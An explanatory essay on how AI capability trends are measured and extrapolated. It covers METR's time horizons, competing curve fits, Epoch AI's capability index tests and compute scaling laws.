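METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal and an automatic scorer. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in the collection it launched in January 2026, and used an expert's figure for those instead.

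Each AI model then attempts every task about six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the same curve gave it an 80% chance of success at 25 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.56, so the curve predicts success on about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. These rates are averages across tasks, and GPT-5's reliability varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

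In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the straightness of the plot is a finding rather than an assumption. The S-shaped curve in the earlier step describes how success falls as tasks get longer, and it doesn't indicate whether horizons level off over time.

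### From seven months to 3.6

When METR introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted them much better than a straight line or a diverging hyperbola. METR did not use a sigmoid because it had seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data would have greatly shifted the fitted ceiling.

In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It did not retest the oldest models, so it combined its earlier estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones. The doubling time over the whole period was still 196 days, or about seven months, but the points lay slightly further from a straight line.

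In the next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a much shorter doubling time of about 3.6 months and found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 10 in a year, compared with 3.3 if it doubles every seven months.

The table gives some of the readings. Those for the three models released between April and August 2025 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR has changed its tasks and corrected its analysis over time, so the rows are not exactly comparable.

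| AI model | Released | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours | |

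The leading horizon was about one hour in March 2025. If it had kept doubling every seven months, it would have been about 7 hours in November 2026, roughly a quarter of the new reading. The change of tasks may explain some of this gap. But on the old trend, the horizon would have been only about 3 hours in February 2026, which is below even the low end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

An exponential can still describe the data well when its forecasts fail, because forecasts depend on the doubling time as much as on the functional form. The 2025 paper predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which at seven months each would be complete in mid-2029. A time horizon that starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours around September 2027.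 Epoch AI also finds that the series has accelerated, but whether it has two straight stretches or one continuous upward bend is a separate question.

Recent readings can mislead a forecaster too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, estimated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth. Two months later, after the reading for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The 27 hours reported in November is much closer to her first forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

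### A diverging hyperbola and a mismatched comparison

In 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out, a contributor to an online forum claimed that METR's horizons were heading for infinity. The post fitted this curve:

h = A/(T − t)^q

where t is the date and T is the date at which the horizon becomes infinite. With q = 1 it is the diverging hyperbola that von Foerster used for population. The fitted T was in late 2025 for q = 1, in May 2026 for q = 2 and on 15 November 2026 for q = 3, two days after von Foerster's doomsday. Even with q = 1, the post reported, the mean squared error was only a third of the exponential's.

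A reader checked the code and found that it had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms. Both methods are legitimate, but they minimise different errors. Fitting logarithms gives a 20% error the same weight for a short horizon as for a long one, so it can leave large absolute errors on the newest models. The post then compared the two curves by their absolute errors, which only the hyperbola had been fitted to minimise.

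When the reader fitted the exponential to the horizons themselves, its total squared error was 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. In a later run, the same reader got 0.209 for the hyperbola. Fitting both curves to logarithms favoured the exponential by a much wider margin. The author accepted the correction and added it to the post.

In the original results, the hyperbola's fit kept improving as q rose, up to 40. The curve's growth rate is q/(T − t), so if q is large and T is far away, the rate hardly changes over the length of the record and the curve is almost an exponential. The improving fit was therefore already evidence for an exponential.

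The dates for q = 1, 2 and 3 have all passed, and measured horizons are still finite. But removing the evidence for a singularity did not show that the exponential is the right curve for long-range forecasts. The same reader tried a double exponential, which fitted about as well as the exponential and predicted much faster growth. A sigmoid with extra parameters had a smaller error than either and predicted much slower growth.

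### A ceiling of about three and a half hours

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the fullest case for a sigmoid. It fits a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 leading models in METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (released in November 2025). The fitted curve has its inflection point at 6 June 2025, so on this fit the fastest growth was already over. METR's original paper had said that a fitted sigmoid would have its inflection point far in the future.

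The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the time horizons, so this comparison has the same flaw as the forum post's. The logistic curve also has one more parameter. Ge and his co-authors acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

The choice of scale also determines which AI models have the most influence on the curve. A 20% error is about 27 minutes for GPT-5 and 48 seconds for GPT-4. When the errors are squared, the one for GPT-5 counts more than a thousand times as much. The inflection date therefore depends almost entirely on models released in the last year or so of the data.

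Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why growth could look exponential and then stop. They separate a model's base ability, which comes mostly from its initial training, from reasoning, meaning further training to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first model in the data with this training. Their equation multiplies the two:

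h = γ₁b(1 + γ₂r)

where b and r are logistic curves in the release date and r counts only for models that reason. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

On this account, base ability grew exponentially until scaling became too expensive. Further gains then came from reasoning, which improved very quickly at first, as new technologies tend to. The combined curve looked like one exponential, but it would flatten without another breakthrough of the same size. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

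The paper proves a result about a simpler version, in which ability is the product of k logistic curves with inflection points spaced α apart. Before the first inflection, the logarithm of ability rises at a constant rate k, which is exponential growth. Between the first and the last, ability at time x is roughly

exp[−(α/2)(k − x/α)²]

and the growth rate of this expression is k − x/α, which falls steadily to zero at the final inflection. The doubling time should therefore lengthen as each technology runs out. METR's got shorter. That counts against the simple version, but the fitted equation can speed up for a while because reasoning starts to contribute only partway through.

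The later readings were not used in either fit, so they can test both. Ge and colleagues do not report the ceiling of their single logistic curve, but it can be estimated because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. The inflection is on 6 June 2025, when the leading horizon was between o3's 1 hour 32 minutes and Grok 4's 1 hour 50 minutes. Since the curve misses by only about 5 minutes, it must have been near 1 hour 43 minutes on that date, which puts its ceiling at roughly 3.4 hours.

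The single sigmoid, which has a ceiling of 3.4 hours, failed within two weeks of the paper's publication on 9 February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, published on 20 February, has an interval entirely above that ceiling. METR had already published an estimate above the ceiling for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, although the interval in the table includes 3.4 hours.

The two-part forecast did better but also appears to have failed. It predicted time horizons below METR's old exponential after July 2026. Doubling every seven months, that exponential gives about 11 hours in November 2026 if it starts from GPT-5's measured horizon, and about 16 if it starts from Claude Opus 4.5's. The best public models reached 27 hours. Some of this gap could be due to new tasks that happened to be easy for their length, but a plateau would also have lengthened the doubling time.

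The data are easily compatible with a later or higher ceiling. Suppose the horizon is now 27 hours and follows a logistic curve that doubled every 3.6 months when it was far below its ceiling. The table shows what different ceilings would imply.

| Ceiling | Average doubling time over the past year | Horizon in one year | Horizon in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 4.1 months | 79 hours | 97 hours |
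| 270 hours | 3.8 months | 143 hours | 248 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 3.6 months | 219 hours | 738 hours |
| None | 3.6 months | 272 hours | 2,743 hours |

A ceiling only ten times the current horizon would have changed the past year's doubling time by less than five days. Reasonable choices in analysing the same data can change it by more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different treatments of the human timings changed the doubling time by up to 10%, or about 11 days.

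Ge and his co-authors call continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts are. If horizons keep rising, an analyst can still fit their equation to the data by adding a third logistic curve for whatever technology came after reasoning. The claim then becomes that progress will stop when breakthroughs stop, which horizon measurements can't test while breakthroughs continue.

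### Four curves for ability

Jonas Moss described a more general version of the problem in a February 2026 reanalysis, which Nguyen and Fithian list among the statistical critiques of METR's chart. Moss compared linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating curves for the growth of ability over time, and could not distinguish between them using METR's data.

METR's method puts ability on the same scale as the logarithm of the time horizon, so equal steps in ability correspond to equal numbers of doublings in the horizon. If ability grows linearly over time, the horizon grows exponentially. If ability follows an upward-bending quadratic or a power law with an exponent above 1, the horizon grows faster than exponentially. If ability follows a saturating curve, the horizon can double only a limited number of times.

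The following example is invented. Each formula gives the number of doublings after t years, starting from a horizon of 4 minutes.

| Ability | 1.5 years | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 2t | 32 minutes | 4.3 hours | 17 hours | 273 hours |
| Quadratic: 1.7t + 0.1t² | 27 minutes | 4.3 hours | 23 hours | 951 hours |
| Power law: 1.696t^1.15 | 26 minutes | 4.3 hours | 22 hours | 679 hours |
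| Saturating hyperbola: 24t/(t + 9) | 43 minutes | 4.3 hours | 11 hours | 52 hours |

Over the first three years, the highest and lowest curves differ by at most a factor of about 1.7, while the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone spans a factor of almost four. Three years later, the quadratic is 18 times as high as the saturating curve.

The saturating curve also shows that a ceiling on ability may matter little in practice, because its limit of 24 doublings corresponds to a horizon of more than a million hours. The more important difference from the other curves is how much it slows over the next few years.

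Readings since then have exceeded what a seven-month doubling time implies. This is evidence against a saturating curve that was already flattening noticeably by 2025, but it does not distinguish a quadratic from a power law, or either from a straight line that became steeper when reasoning models arrived.

### How the unit of measurement changes the curve

All these fits take the horizon as given. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's human time makes it harder for AI by the same amount. If that is wrong, the horizon curve can bend because of the unit of measurement, even if AI is improving at the same rate as before.

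Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve f that never falls:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log₂ t)

where α is the AI model's ability. They found that f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks in that stretch are about equally hard for AI, however long they take people. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

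The time horizon is the task length at which βf equals α. It follows that

growth rate of log horizon = (growth rate of α)/(β × slope of f)

When ability improves at a steady pace, the horizon grows quickly where f is flat and more slowly where f is steep. Some of the growth from GPT-4's 4 minutes to half an hour may have been fast because it fell on the flat stretch of f.

When Nguyen and Fithian fitted curves to some families of tasks and tested them on others, the new curves predicted AI success better than the baseline on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

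Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, once rescaled, almost match METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), and do so more closely than their improved horizon estimates do. The straight line on METR's chart may therefore show a steady rise in ability more accurately than it shows the length of tasks that AI can do.

None of this shows what happens beyond the longest tasks in the data, which take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why f should stay straight there. Even if ability keeps rising at the same pace, horizons will seem to approach a ceiling if f becomes steep and to take off if it becomes flat.

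METR had tested some of its assumptions in a March 2026 research note by Alexander Barry. METR's usual method gives each AI model its own β, the rate at which success falls with task length. Barry found that using a single β for all the models predicted held-out results better. Fitting a flexible curve to each model separately did not improve the predictions, probably because there was too little data for each one. Nguyen and Fithian got their improvement by sharing one flexible curve across all the models.

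They also found that repeated attempts at a task carry less information than their number suggests. If attempts were independent, an AI model would get the same result every time on about 60% of the tasks it tried, but it did so on 83%.

### When matching people makes the horizon infinite

A different measure could make steady progress look like a diverging hyperbola. METR measures the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. An alternative is to measure the length beyond which the model does worse than a skilled person. If AI came to match skilled people at every length, this human-relative horizon would be infinite, even though AI's ability would still be limited.

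Suppose that both AI and people do worse on longer tasks, and that their log-odds of success fall in a straight line with each doubling of length. AI has an advantage of c on one-minute tasks but loses d more than people do with every doubling. The two are equal after c/d doublings, so:

log₂ (human-relative horizon in minutes) = c/d

If d shrinks by a constant amount each year and reaches zero at date T, then c/d is proportional to 1/(T − t). The logarithm of the horizon then follows a hyperbola that diverges at T, so the horizon grows even faster than the forum post proposed. With c = 3, the human-relative horizon is 32 minutes when d is 0.6, about 17 hours when d is 0.3, and more than 17,000 hours when d is 0.15.

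But if progress instead raises c by a constant amount each year and leaves d unchanged, the human-relative horizon grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. The forecast depends on whether AI is improving at tasks of every length or specifically at long ones. Barry's finding that a single β fits best weakly supports the first possibility, because it is what we would expect if success falls off at the same rate for old and new AI models. The support is weak because separate values of β are hard to estimate, so a shared value could predict better even if the true values were slowly changing.

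If the time horizon became infinite in this way, AI could do any task of the tested kind that a skilled software engineer can do. But it might still be unable to make research breakthroughs, and it might not improve any further.

### Timing the long tasks

The longest tasks matter most for detecting a slowdown and are the hardest to measure. Of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had human timings for only five. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set. When an AI model succeeds on nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends on a few failures, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. A curve that levelled off at 20 hours would have looked much the same on these tasks as one that kept rising. The series could not have continued without the harder tasks in the November 2026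 report.

The human times also contain errors. METR treats each task's length as known exactly and ignores failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler found that including the failures raised AI horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These errors hardly affect the doubling time, because they shift the whole series up or down.

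An error in the recorded task times that grows with task length would change the measured doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If it had, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short. From 15 minutes to 16 hours is six doublings, but if the recorded times were right at the short end and half what they should be at the long end, the true number would be seven. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then correspond to a true one of about 3.1 months. If the recorded times for long tasks were too long instead, progress would seem faster than it is.

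### Work without an automatic scorer

METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work because they are self-contained and a program can check the answers. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged the whole result than when a program scored it. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so a two-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

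The November 2026 report added open-ended tasks relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of the results. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers, where developers can train AI by rewarding correct solutions. That trend gives little guidance on how quickly AI will improve at tasks without them.

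The time a task takes humans may not be the right measure for other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried the method on video understanding, this time had little relation to AI success. A separate group found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. When the relation is weak, an analyst can still calculate a time horizon and fit a curve to it, but neither is much help in judging which tasks AI can do.

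Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's series with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. He calculates that, at 80% success, METR's trend implies horizons 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The METR horizons in his comparison are extrapolated from an index of other benchmark scores, which could account for part of the gap. The slower growth is harder to explain by a difference in units, because a constant conversion factor between benchmark tasks and office work would not change the doubling time.

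## Epoch AI's test of eight curves on four measures of AI capability

METR's time horizons measure AI progress on only one kind of work. In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether AI capabilities had accelerated more generally. It fitted eight curves to four measures, including METR's, and compared how well each curve predicted the performance of later AI models.

### Why benchmark scores level off

FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of hard mathematics problems, shows how quickly scores on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 100% can approach the limit. When its hardest section, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. The next model can gain at most 2.4 percentage points, however much better it is. A sigmoid fitted to these scores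 would level off near 100% because the test's scale ends there, whether or not AI is still improving.

Benchmarks typically reach this point within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so a longer record has to join several of them together. Epoch does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation for the expected score p:

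p = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which measures how sharply it separates models of similar capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from a table of which model scored what on which benchmark.

The score p can't exceed 1, but C has no maximum. Suppose capability rises by 14 points a year and a benchmark has a slope of 0.21, Epoch's estimate for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI.

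| Year | Capability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −21 | 1% |
| 1 | −7 | 19% |
| 2 | +7 | 81% |
| 3 | +21 | 99% |
| 4 | +35 | 99.9% |

The score seems to take off and then stall, although capability rises by the same amount every year.

### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch used these measures:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.
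- METR's 50% time horizon, which Epoch converted to logarithms.
- A mathematics index, which Epoch built from individual questions in FrontierMath and several easier sets.
- An index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, without external tools.

In the table of curves, y is the measure and t is the number of years since the first observation.

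| Curve | Equation or rule |
|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | A single line, or a line with a bend if BIC favours one |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t), with c at least 0 |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct², with c at least 0 |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct), with c above 0 |
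| Diverging hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

The power law here speeds up, unlike the one for bacterial fitness. METR's series is in logarithms, so a straight line means that the time horizon grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means that it grows double-exponentially.

Epoch prepared each dataset in four ways. The first kept only models that beat every earlier model, and the second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third recorded the best available score on every day. The fourth also used daily values, but drew a sloping line between records instead of a flat step. The choice of method matters because a company that splits one large improvement into ten small releases adds nine data points without making more progress.

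### One step of the test

Epoch tested the curves on an expanding window of data, refitting them by least squares each time it added an observation. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. Epoch scored the predictions by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss. It chose the error over the six months after each window as its main score before running the comparison, so it could not later pick a period that favoured a particular curve.

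The table applies three of the curves to a single window. It uses the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, plus GPT-3.5's score from Epoch AI's earlier analysis. The fitted data end with GPT-5 in August 2025. The first four rows cover the next six months, and the last row is for 15 months ahead.

| Model | Released | Score | Single line | Quadratic | Reasoning line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
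| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 147.9 | 154.8 | 152.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 149.0 | 157.4 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 149.6 | 158.8 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 151.1 | 162.5 | 157.3 |
| Six-month error | | | 4.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 158.4 | 182.7 | 167.9 |

The single line comes out too low because it averages the slow years with the fast ones, while the quadratic comes out too high because it represents the change of pace as a steady acceleration. One window is weak evidence, and Epoch's ranking averages the errors from all windows.

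To test each ranking, Epoch dropped one observation at a time (or a tenth of the observations, for daily data) and checked whether another curve did better. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a set of "best-performing" curves. The ECI data has fewer than 20 record-setting models, so a curve could join the set by beating the winner in a single trial. Epoch describes the technique as approximate.

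The test is also not completely blind. Epoch AI explains that the index estimates all its scores jointly, so results for new models can slightly change the scores of old ones. The later scores used to test the curves had therefore already influenced the earlier scores used to fit them.

### Two lines on three measures, one line on the fourth

The curve that separates reasoning from non-reasoning models did best across the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

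Several other accelerating curves also predicted each measure well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Curves that score similarly over six months can diverge widely later. In the worked example, the quadratic and the reasoning line differ by about 5 points in February 2026 and by nearly 15 in November.

The word "reasoning" also covers more than one change. Within a few months, developers began training models more heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and using much more computing power to answer each question. The test can show when the pace changed, but not which of these changes caused it.

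WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. Epoch suggests as a reason that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. But the WeirdML record includes only about a year of models from before the change, so the test could easily have missed a break.

Agreement among the other measures is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it looks, because they all concentrate on programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields can be checked, which suits reinforcement learning. The mathematics index and the ECI also share some benchmarks, including FrontierMath.

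### A break that the earlier data did not contain

A smooth curve extends whatever bend is already in the data, so it cannot predict a change that the data show no sign of. For example, by the end of June 2024, six models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had set record ECI scores, and a straight line through those scores rises by 4.2 points a year. Extending the line gives about 130 for September and 131 for December. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, came out in those months and scored 136.6 and 142.7.

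The accelerating curves would not have done better than the straight line. The six scores bend slightly downwards, but Epoch allows the quadratic and the log-augmented line to bend only upwards, so the best fit for either is the same straight line. Adding o1-mini to the fitted data steepens the line to 5.3 points a year, but its forecast for o1 is still 9 points too low.

The reasoning split could not have predicted the break either, because there were no reasoning models to fit in June 2024. In 2026, Epoch chose where to divide the data, knowing what had happened. The split's success shows that progress was steady after the break, which is useful for short forecasts, but it does not help predict the next break.

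Even for a known break, the estimated date depends on the curve. Epoch AI had earlier placed the ECI's acceleration in April 2024, five months before o1-mini, and the one in METR's series in October. The ECI date is probably early partly because a bent line without a jump has to start turning before a sudden rise in order to reach it. Estimates of the break's size also vary. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, based on data going back to 2021, was about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after, though it warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. In the September 2026 update, which uses data starting with GPT-4, the estimates are 6 and 14.

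### Forecasts and scores since April

In its September update, Epoch AI fitted a line to 13 record-setting reasoning models, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and extended it to January 2027. The line runs from 165.3 to 166.1 during September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, almost exactly on the line.

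By November Astra's score was 169, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. The line gives 167.9 for Fable 5.2's release date, with a 90% prediction interval that ends at about 173.9, so the new score is at the very edge of the interval.

Part of the gap may come from Epoch's switch that month to a Bayesian version of the index, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* as giving better-justified uncertainty estimates. But the switch moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, and Fable 5.2 is 6 points from the line. Fable 5.2 is still only one data point, as Bogaart and colleagues note. Epoch's interval also accounts for errors in the scores and scatter around the line, but not for another break, so it is too narrow for anyone who thinks a break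 is likely.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's progress had already sped up. In November 2026, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the 2024 break came from OpenAI. OpenAI sped up about twofold and held most of the records for a while, so its trend became the frontier trend. Anthropic sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Epoch's scores are roughly consistent with this. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 12 points a year between July 2023 and September 2025, then by 24 points in the year to November 2026.

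METR examined the same acceleration using Anthropic's own version of the index. It estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 and thought AI's contribution to research had probably caused much of it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR cited no decisive evidence for this, and according to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic was late to adopt the large-scale reasoning training that had sped up OpenAI's progress.

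If Anthropic was catching up on a known technique, its scores may keep rising in a straight line at the new pace. If AI is speeding up AI research, the line should keep getting steeper. A year of scores is too short a record to show which explanation is right.

### Whether the scale made the break

Item response theory removes the benchmark's ceiling, but only by assuming a shape for the relation between capability and score. Suppose we replace capability with "strength", S = e^(kC), and difficulty with T = e^(kD), for any positive k. The equation becomes:

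p = S^(α/k)/(S^(α/k) + T^(α/k))

Using S instead of C gives exactly the same predicted score for every model on every benchmark, but steady growth in C becomes exponential growth in S. Benchmark results can't show which scale is right, so whether progress on the ECI is "linear" or "exponential" depends partly on the choice of unit. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear in the sense that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but accepts that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

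Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the 2024 break could be an artefact of measurement. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models and concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which suit those models. Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. The index assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. If that is wrong, the index could record part of this change in the tests as faster progress in the models.

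Lewis makes a similar argument about METR's series, which combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would seem to speed up when models moved from one set to the other, and METR's scores do turn upwards at about that point. WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark with a gentle slope, so if he is right it should show no break, and it doesn't. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and Epoch's explanation for WeirdML fits just as well.

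The ECI scores cannot rule out his explanation for the change in slope. The record-setting non-reasoning models all score below 138 and the reasoning models all score above 136, so the two trends barely overlap on the scale. Stretching the scale below 137 by a factor of 2.3 would make them equally steep. Stretching cannot change the order of the models, however, and in February 2025 Epoch's trend for reasoning models was already 8 points above its trend for non-reasoning models. The one-off jump is therefore better established than the faster improvement afterward.

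The newest capability scores also depend on how Epoch AI treats perfect benchmark scores. It changes 100% to 99.9%, because a perfect score would imply infinite capability under the equation and the Bayesian method cannot use scores of exactly 0% or 100%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, an expected score of 99.9% puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% puts it 22 points above. Scores on other benchmarks reduce this effect, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice still affects the results. It should matter most for the strongest models, which have the most near-perfect scores.

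### Eight curves without a ceiling

Epoch's test could have detected a simple slowdown, because two of its eight curves, the piecewise line and the reasoning split, can become less steep. It found acceleration instead on three of the four measures. The test could not have found a plateau ahead, because none of the curves levels off towards a ceiling.

A curve with a ceiling could have matched the ECI well. Consider this one, where t is the number of years since o1-mini came out in September 2024:

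ECI = 136.4 + 95.5t/(t + 5)

This curve has a ceiling of about 232, yet it stays within one point of Epoch's line for reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026. It gives 165 for Fable 5.2's release date, which is 9 points too low, so it now looks doubtful. A curve with a higher ceiling, or a sigmoid that has not yet begun to slow, would be much harder to rule out.

The index could also flatten even if AI progress doesn't slow. Epoch scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90%. As models master the existing tests, Epoch can extend the index only if people keep writing harder ones.

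## Returns to AI compute: power laws with a floor and curves that saturate

All eight of Epoch's curves plot capability against calendar time. AI developers more often plot it against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because they have to pay for compute. Most of the equations they fit are called "power laws", but only some of these level off.

### One name, with and without a floor

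A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, or prediction error, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of model size, of the amount of training text and of compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. For compute alone, such a law has the form

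L = (C₀/C)^α

where L is loss, C is compute, and C₀ and α are constants. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage, however low it already is, so the loss can get as close to zero as one likes. Their equation for a model with N parameters (its adjustable numbers) and D training tokens behaves the same way:

L = [(N₀/N)^(α/β) + D₀/D]^β

A loss of zero would mean predicting every token with certainty. No model could do that on ordinary text, because writers can continue most sentences in more than one way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted an equation with an added constant:

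L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

More parameters shrink the second term and more text shrinks the third, but neither changes E, the floor. The fitted value of E was 1.69. A model at that floor would be as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens (e^1.69).

The power law for bacterial fitness therefore rises without limit, while Kaplan's falls towards zero and Hoffmann's falls towards 1.69. Whether to expect a floor depends on the data. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) predicts none for models that learn from physics calculations, because those data contain no random noise.

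### Ten times the compute

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to learn from less text. If the developer chooses the split that minimises loss, the error above the floor follows a single power of compute:

L − E = K × C^(−αβ/(α + β))

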